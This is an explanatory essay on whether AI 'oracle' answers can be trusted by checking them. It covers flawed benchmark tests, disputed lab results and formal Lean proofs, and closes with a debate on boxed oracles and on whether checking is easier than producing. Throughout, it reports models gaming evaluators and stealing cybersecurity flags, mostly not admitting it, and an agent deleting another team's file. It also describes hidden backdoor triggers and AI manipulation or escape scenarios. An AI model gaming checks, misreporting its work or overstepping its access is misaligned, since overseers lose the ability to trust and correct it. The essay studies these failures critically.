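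A search for high scores also exploits mistakes in the scoring. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems with colleagues in 2025, described an example. They asked for a shape in which each corner is equally far from four others. Because computers round decimals, the evaluator accepted distances that were almost equal. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in nearly the same place, which made the differences between the distances too small for the evaluator to detect.

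This is another form of the specification gap. The evaluator serves as the formal question, so the answer is trustworthy only to the extent that the evaluator measures what the asker meant. A stronger search makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find answers that score well but are not what the asker meant.

### Tests that reject good answers or accept bad ones

Programmers usually judge a change to a program by running a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bugs in Python software, measures AI systems the same way. The model gets a description of a bug and has to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the collection in 2024.

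In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Those 82 are about 16% of the whole collection, even if the other 362 problems have no serious flaws.

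The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests also checked for requirements that weren't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

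Such a test rejects good answers but doesn't let bad ones through, so for someone who only wants a working repair it is a nuisance, not a danger. It is more misleading as a measure of the model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, its written reasoning included the required name, recalled from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, so passing was partly a sign of memory.

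A test that accepts bad answers is unsound. Cybersecurity exercises often hide a secret string, the "flag", inside a computer, and anyone who produces the flag is presumed to have broken in. The flag works as a certificate only if there is no easier way to get it. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 such tasks. They produced the flag in 41.5% of attempts but solved the task honestly in only 26.1%. In the other attempts that produced the flag, they had searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the testing software's files.

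Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and eight models still obtained flags by cheating. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated can't replace a check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on similar tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

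The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in ordinary work. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports rates on the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

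In one run described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A test that measured only free space would have passed the agent. Faisal also notes that the rates are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

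The best of these rates are low enough to make an agent useful, but they count only the cheating that somebody noticed. An asker who relies on the test alone cannot tell the 0.8% from the rest.

Having other AI agents repeat the work may not help, because they may not be independent. In experiments with more than 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that when passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. Agents meant to confirm one another's results should therefore work without seeing them.

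### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Laboratory results raise the same problem, because someone has to interpret the measurements. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, heats them and examines the products, using recipes chosen by AI. In November 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

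The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software then adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. The A-Lab counted a recipe as successful if more than half of the powder appeared to be the target.

In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes and found errors in the analysis of 35. For 18 of them, the model fitted the measurements too badly to prove anything. Three were compounds already in a standard crystal database.

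The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned the order of the atoms. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two metals share positions at random. The A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated structures, which contains only ordered crystals. Many of its "new" materials were ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew, so to claim they were new, the A-Lab had to show that their atoms were ordered.

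For one compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the ordered version would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak and closely matches a disordered mixture that chemists have studied for years. For a compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns, so this measurement can hardly distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues argue that the more reasonable explanation is then the known disordered material, a relative of Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

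Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He conceded, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the samples. His team also changed the paper. The current version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and lists four more as inconclusive. It counts disordered versions as successes and describes the targets as "new to the lab", meaning they were absent from the data behind the lab's recipes. It acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. A summary line below the abstract still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

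The critics have largely won the argument about novelty, since the revised text no longer relies on it. The two sides still disagree about what some of the powders contain. Szymanski and colleagues reanalysed the patterns by hand and maintain that in all 36 cases the measurements can be explained only if the target is present.

Leeman and colleagues exposed the problem by recovering the measurements from the published graphs and reanalysing them, without making any of the powders again. This was enough because the robots had done their work and the mistakes lay in the interpretation. A second laboratory that repeated the recipes and used the same software would probably have obtained the same peaks and drawn the same wrong conclusions.

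An experiment is more convincing when the AI system could not have influenced it. In February 2025 Google announced that its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents, had explained how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA build their own shells and take tails from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had already found this in the laboratory but not yet published it, so the system could not have copied their result.

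The success was less striking than it first seemed, because *New Scientist* later reported that the system's inputs included a 2023 paper by the same team that already described these pieces of DNA as stealing tails from viruses. The confirmation came from a single research group, which was working with Google on the trial. Replication by several independent laboratories would be stronger evidence.

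### What a clean record proves

If a program fails on a fraction p of all cases, the chance that it passes all n tests drawn independently at random from those cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 such tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 tests without a failure, a failure rate above 1% is therefore hard to believe.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of passing n independent tests when each fails with probability p, equal to 5%. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were higher, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. Showing by testing that a program fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. That takes 35 days at one test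 a second, but running three million tests on a drug or a bridge is not feasible.

Choosing the best of many candidates weakens the bound. If an oracle submits 1,000 programs that each fail in 1% of cases, about 49 of them will pass 300 tests by luck. An asker who keeps one of these and quotes the bound will be wrong about the program's failure rate. The remedy is to test the chosen program again on cases that were not used to choose it.

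The bound also assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones, and an adversary can arrange for them to differ. Suppose an oracle writes a program that works perfectly unless its input contains one particular 64-bit string. A random string has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching it, so a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. The bound is still correct for random inputs, but it doesn't apply if someone who knows the string can supply it to the program.

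In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars cleaned their exhaust fully during the test and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Any laboratory could have repeated the official test and obtained the same clean result. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary traffic.

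Askers can make such tricks harder by choosing the tests secretly, after the oracle has answered, and by drawing them from real use. Interactive proofs rely on a similar precaution, but they also have a mathematical guarantee, which program tests lack, that a false claim will probably fail a random challenge. A program can also behave correctly until a certain date, or until an event that no tester can stage.

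### When the test is the danger

People can check a proof without doing what it describes, but they have to run a program to test it and make the product to test a recipe. If the oracle is hostile, running the program or making the product may be its goal. Harm can occur even during a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to several recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real outside targets when testers had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

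The more tightly a test is contained, the less damage a bad answer can do, but the less the test shows about real use. A program on an isolated computer cannot attack other machines, but it may behave differently once it is connected. Similarly, a microbe that is harmless in a sealed flask may cause harm in a river.

Repeating an experiment strengthens the evidence but adds to this risk. If each of ten laboratories has a one in 1,000 chance of accidentally releasing a dangerous organism, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1%. For most answers, a failed test only breaks a ceramic or wastes an afternoon, so people can simply try them. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, the asker needs good reason to think the test is safe before anyone runs it.

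## Proofs too long for anyone to read

People can check a formal proof without reading it, and without making or releasing anything. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and had become perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no explanatory paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof correct a day later. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end at that point.

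### The hypothesis in one line

Aaronson gives the version that is easiest to understand in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It concerns how many primes there are up to a number n. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The real count is 78,498, so this estimate is off by 129. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 here. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the estimate is roughly right, but they could not rule out much larger errors.

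Mathlib uses Riemann's own version, which is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. These have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the "real part". The formal statement, apart from its name, takes one line of Lean. Its parts, in order, are:

| Lean | Meaning |
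|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The negative even numbers are exceptions because ζ is known to be zero there. The number 1 is an exception because ζ is undefined there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

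Small details matter here, as they did in Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the expression with n + 1 covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. If it used n + 2 instead, −2 would no longer be an exception, and the statement would be false.

Alpöge and Claude did not write this line and had no chance to shape it to suit their proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on Mathlib's formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared.

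The code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of its 175,187 modules, or files, contain the whole claim and the rest only support it.

### Certified within a day

The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities gives four grounds for certifying the proof. They answer the four questions Buzzard published eight days before the release.

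1. **The statement is right.** It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in this file.
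4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with correctness proofs of their own. They worked on a plain data file, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

The third step guards against disguised definitions. For example, a dishonest prover could define a private version of "riemannZeta" that always equals 1. That function has no zeros, so the same line of Lean would be true and very easy to prove.

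The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran checks on the day of the release. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The code must be compiled first, which takes 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

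The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Another checker, lean4lean, could not finish checking five modules until he raised its step limit. Lean's official kernel accepted every module separately, but it uses only one thread, and Maier reports that its run on the complete export was still unfinished on the morning of November 22.

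None of these problems is evidence against the proof. A sound checker may fail to return a result on a valid proof, and no checker rejected this one. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero. On the first day, Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, but he saw no sign of that here and expected the proof to stand.

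### What has become cheaper

A long formal proof takes machine time to check, and people need time to vet the statement, understand the argument and reuse the work. Somebody also has to write the proof first, which used to be the main obstacle.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on long computer calculations. The journal's referees were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13.4 million lines. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs can be far longer than necessary, but writing a formal proof clearly takes much less time than it did.

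The more people doubted a theorem, the more a formal proof adds to their confidence. The Kepler project removed a doubt that the referees could not. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he was already 99.9% sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that mathematically the formal version "tells us essentially nothing". Every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and they are almost always wrong, so the machine checks supply nearly all the evidence for Alpöge's proof.

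A large computer can easily check the Fermat proof, but doing so is impractical for most reviewers. The proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on the large machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard. Borrowing a computer from the prover's owner is reasonable between colleagues, but if the prover were hostile, the reviewer could not simply trust the computer either. The export of the Riemann proof can be checked with con-leche in minutes, without compiling the proof, by anyone who has about 50 gigabytes of memory.

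External checkers do not yet scale to the largest developments, and de Moura reported in October that people in the Lean community were already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. If the figures for the Riemann proof grew in proportion, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.5 terabytes. Con-leche could check it in about three hours on 64 threads but would need almost 3 terabytes of memory, so memory would be the main constraint. De Moura wants a binary format for exported proofs, and external checkers that can work incrementally, so that a small change does not require rechecking everything.

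Vetting the statement of the Riemann hypothesis took hardly any new work only because experts had already vetted it. AI has not removed the need for this work. For the Hodge conjecture, reviewers would still have to read all the new definitions before they could learn anything from a proof.

### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

Volunteers began trying to shorten the Riemann proof as soon as it appeared. They found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs. Jay reports that deleting everything unused would have removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

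On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a shorter proof that he, his colleagues and Claude had produced. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A second edition, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Sernau explained that he had replaced definitions with what they stand for until he had one long, flat proof. This exposed steps he could simplify across module boundaries, and he then packed the result into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

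The compact edition builds in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already installed. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, found that all six kernels available with Lean accepted it. The checks took five hours in total. He could not use comparator's protective sandbox on the university's computers, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.

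The theorems in the new version are identical to the old ones, so nobody had to vet their statements again. This is a strength of the oracle proposal, because when an AI system rewrites a formal proof, a machine can confirm that the new version proves the same thing. If the system rewrote a 1,000-page paper instead, readers would have to look for new mistakes on every page.

The rewrite is also relevant to the size limits that worry de Moura. The first proof an AI system finds may be much longer than necessary, so an asker could reasonably demand a shorter one. How much other proofs would shrink is unknown. The Riemann export is already about 3,000 times smaller than the 200-terabyte proof about colouring Pythagorean triples, which nobody has reduced to a readable length.

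### Using a theorem without its proof

If an oracle proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could use the result without understanding why it is true. They have published thousands of results that assume the hypothesis or one of its generalisations. For example, Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake, provided the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. That condition is still unproved, but a verified proof of it would guarantee that Miller's test is always correct, even if the proof were too long for anyone to read.

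Volunteers soon combined the new proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a number's divisors for every number above 5,040. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full comparator run. The volunteers used the statement of Alpöge's theorem without needing to understand his argument. The theorem covers only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, so papers that assume the hypothesis for wider families are still conditional.

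Reusing the proof itself is harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad and colleagues argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to write a formal proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions, while another team was already working on one. That team tried to clean up the AI-written code for the eight-dimensional case, but found it easier to start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value.

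Buzzard is therefore continuing his own Fermat project, which has £1 million of public funding over five years. He is formalising a more modern proof, adding its basic concepts to Mathlib and preparing a document in which people can explore the argument. Anthropic's proof provides none of these, although it is stronger evidence that the theorem is true than his unfinished project can provide.

People do reuse some formal code, such as Mathlib. Alpöge's proof depends directly only on Mathlib, and his final theorem uses Mathlib's definitions. The Fermat proof also uses earlier work. Its main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an existing formal proof by other people covers the smaller ones.

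A lack of legal permission can also be an obstacle. Alpöge released the original Riemann code without a licence, while Sernau's version has one that lets anyone use, change and distribute it.

### Whether it is enough to know that a theorem is true

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). People had more reason to trust Alpöge's theorem, whose proof they could not follow, than Masullo's argument, which they could read.

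Even with machine checking, proofs remain much harder to understand than to verify. Alpöge chose not to publish a written version he had drafted with Claude. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and said it was about 60,000, as Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When Sernau released the shorter proof, no mathematician had read that one in full either.

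People have at least worked out how the argument is organised. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes three stages:

1. The proof establishes an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers.
2. It shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would break this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. It uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage has ruled out. Apart from the known exceptions, every zero must therefore have real part ½.

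The last two stages use well-understood methods, so the first is the difficult one. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. As of November 22, the guide still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Lean has checked Alpöge's code but not the guide, so a faulty explanation of a correct proof could still mislead readers, as Bastounis and colleagues warned in the case of the Navier–Stokes equations.

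Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. The code is long and there is no paper, which makes the proof harder to learn from but does not make the theorem less certain. Kernel bugs, disguised definitions and unfinished checks would be reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but the checks in November addressed all three.

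Avigad and colleagues make the same distinction for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They find the written version mostly incomprehensible but accept that the Lean version leaves little doubt about the result. They worry that a focus on correctness alone may discourage the research that leads to understanding.

Other complaints are about credit. In November 2026 a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they object that the earlier human work behind the proof did not receive proper credit. Missing credit does not make a proof less valid, but it may make the proof harder to understand, since readers would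 look for the ideas in the earlier papers.

By September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration about AI companies' treatment of the subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories argue that companies harm mathematics when they solve its problems to benchmark their models. Their objection does not depend on the answers being wrong, so better proof checkers would not resolve it.

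AI companies can supply both a formal proof and an explanation. When Claude obtained a new result about the zeros of the zeta function in August 2026, it also wrote a paper. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the work to understand how it related to earlier research. Anthropic also reports that a Lean version passed a check by comparator. Avigad and colleagues praise the result because it contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on it.

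The most serious argument that people who rely on an oracle need understanding comes from the mathematician Henry Cohn. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), he argues that people cannot simply tell mathematicians what they want to know and receive the answer, because those who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Miller's test is a counterexample, because mathematicians knew exactly which missing fact they needed and what they would do with it. Cohn's point is stronger in new areas of research, where the asker may not know enough to state a useful question.

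## Which valuable questions can be answered this way

Premise 5 of the proposal is that enough important questions have answers that people can check. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved has such a question. One objection, made before the major AI proofs of 2026, is that few other people do, so an oracle limited to provable answers would be safe only because nobody could do much with it.

### An oracle that outputs one bit

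Yudkowsky presents this objection in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue in which Alice proposes safer and safer oracles and Bob finds a problem with each. Alice first suggests sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a radio link as its only output. Bob answers that the AI can still manipulate the people who listen. Alice then suggests limiting its output to a few bits, enough to tell people which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. But the AI might pick the policy that helps some future hostile AI, and nobody could tell.

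Alice's last design works as follows.

1. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice.
2. The AI writes a proof.
3. A checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not.
4. Thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the checker, so nobody ever reads the proof.

When the AI chooses between two policies, a harmful answer looks just like a helpful one. In this system, the output can be 1 only if the theorem has a proof, so the AI can only produce the 1 or fail to. Bob agrees that the complete system might work but calls it useless.

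Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. Its researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true. He estimates that the box would have put them a week or a month ahead, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, perhaps about the design of a safe AI. Bob objects that the AI could hide a fatal trick in the design.

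Each answer is limited to one bit, but an asker can get a longer answer through a series of questions. Comments on Arbital compare the box to a solver for logical formulas and point out that an asker can recover a whole solution by asking whether one starts with 1 or with 0, then doing the same for each later digit. For example, someone who wants the smaller factor of 8,051 can ask for a proof that a divisor lies between 2 and 45, or between 46 and 89. Only the second has a proof. Continuing to halve the range leads to 83 in about seven steps. The same method could extract the design of a machine, although the AI would have some influence over the result if several designs passed. But people would first have to state formally what the machine must do, which is the difficulty Bob describes.

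### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

Claude and Levent Alpöge have since proved the theorem that Alice chose. The result supports Bob in one respect, because people had already supplied both the question and its formal statement. The proof matters a great deal to number theorists, but knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't make any AI system safer.

It is also an imperfect test of Alice's box because Alpöge published the whole proof, which others could study and shorten. But the volunteers who derived Robin's inequality needed only to know that the theorem is true, and they could have learned that from a trustworthy 1.

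Bob's argument looks weaker when he dismisses mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool. Alice replied that the box might take mathematics beyond what people could do in two hundred years. OpenAI's papers of October 2026 alone settled 372 major open problems, which makes her suggestion seem less fanciful than it did then.

Bob also generalises from an unusual field. MIRI's researchers were trying to find the right definitions, so they seldom had a precise theorem to prove. Programmers have many, such as "this program never crashes", which people wanted proved for thousands of programs long before Claude proved versions of it for 123 software libraries.

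Whether "enough" questions qualify therefore depends on what people expect the oracle to achieve. Bob wants what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal achievement, one that could protect the world from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a while, and antibiotics would not do that. Someone who wants safer software or better schedules can accept premise 5 much more easily than someone who wants the oracle to prevent a catastrophe. Arbital concludes that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should explain in detail how they would use it, since the details often show that the plan is unsafe or useless.

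### Questions with a full certificate

For some questions, a checker can verify the full answer to the formal version. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. The evidence for a yes is a formal proof, while a no may need only a single even number as a counterexample, which a program can check by trying every prime below it, unless the number is too large. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the question, which is fairly easy for a statement this short, and whether the answer is worth the effort of finding it.

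A hospital has three operating theatres and seven operations, which take 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 hours, and it wants the schedule that finishes soonest. The oracle puts the 5-hour operation and a 3-hour one in the first theatre, both 4-hour operations in the second, and the other three in the third. Every theatre finishes after 8 hours. No schedule can finish sooner, because the operations take 24 hours in total and three theatres cannot do 24 hours of work in less than 8.

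The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that each operation appears once. Even if the oracle's best schedule took 8½ hours, the arithmetic would show that a better one could save at most half an hour, so the hospital might stop looking. But the certificate doesn't show that the surgeons estimated the times correctly, or that finishing early matters more than treating the most urgent patient first.

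### Questions that need an agreed specification

A checker can certify the design of a chip or a program once people have agreed what it should do. They agreed long ago on what some parts of a chip should do, such as the part that divides numbers. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the answer is about 1.33382. Testers could not have tried every case, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers.

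An oracle that designs a new division circuit could prove that the circuit gives the correct result for every pair of inputs. An international standard defines the correct result as the exact quotient rounded to the nearest number the chip can represent. Engineers would still have to check whether the manufactured chip matches the proven design and whether its timing or power use reveals secret data.

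Other specifications are political choices. Suppose a city wants a program that assigns pupils to schools. The city could require that no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got, which economists call a stable assignment. The oracle can prove that its program produces a stable assignment for every set of preferences.

The city still has to decide how schools should rank pupils, for example whether having a sibling at the school counts for more than living nearby. It also has to decide whether stability matters more than giving as many pupils as possible their first choice. After the council has voted and someone has put the decision in formal terms, a checker can confirm that the program follows it, including for the families who lose out.

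### Questions with no known certificate

Many of the questions people most want to ask a superintelligence have no known certificate. Suppose an oracle gives a 10% chance of a war between major powers in the next 30 years. A program can check that the oracle's probabilities add up to 100%, and people can score its past forecasts of elections or harvests, but the long-range forecast itself is almost impossible to check. Thirty years without such a war would be nearly as likely if the true chance were 5% as if it were 10%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take well over a hundred such periods, or more than 3,000 years. People therefore have to judge whether skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones.

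Policy questions also involve values. An oracle might advise a city to charge drivers $10 to enter the centre, predicting that traffic will fall by 15%. A checker can confirm that the predicted revenue follows from the predicted traffic, and others can rerun the oracle's model. The city can also try the charge for a year and count the cars. But it cannot observe what would have happened that year without the charge, and counting cars cannot settle whether cleaner air justifies the cost to a nurse who drives to work at night.

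People can check a plan for building safe superintelligent AI by rerunning its experiments on existing models and verifying any proofs it contains. They must still judge whether the results will hold for a system much more capable than any they have tested. If they judge wrongly, trying the plan may reveal the mistake too late to correct it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who want to hand such work to AI systems often reply that checking work is easier than doing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can decide whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it.

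In "AGI Ruin", a June 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argues that this is not enough when the stakes are highest. He says no output of a superhuman AI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. A plan takes effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands, and the AI has considered possibilities that its readers have not. Bob's complaint about the one-bit box makes the same point about the opposite case, where people can check the output but cannot save the world with it.

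Christiano replied the same month that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks experience of research and development in almost every field shows that checking work is much easier than producing it.

Later in 2022, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued against the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. People often support it with examples such as solving equations and guessing passwords, which belong to the class NP. Wentworth thought these examples proved little about other tasks, because theorists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he compared writing a program that eventually stops, which is trivial, with deciding whether a given program stops, which no method can do in every case.

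Christiano answered with an analogy to a pile of sand. Making a pile more than 6 inches tall is easy, but checking one that is 6.0000001 inches tall takes very precise instruments. In practice, the person checking can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

Wentworth replied that an adversary can look for cases that deceive both the checker and the person who relies on it. He thought reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss mistakes. If missing one carried the death penalty, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that people can delegate work to AI as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

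A meaningful chance of catching a bad answer may be enough if the prover wants to keep its position and people can undo the damage, but not if one bad answer could be fatal. A sound checker avoids this problem because it rejects every false answer, however well disguised. For anything people can state formally, the oracle proposal is therefore an organised version of Christiano's advice to send back whatever is not clearly right.

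The two also disagreed about whether people can recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. Christiano had looked at entries in a contest for malicious programs that look innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Wentworth said that people would not notice the cases in which this fails, and cited jury trials, where jurors often cannot tell which lawyer has exposed a real flaw in the other's case. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can also prove it by using it to break in.

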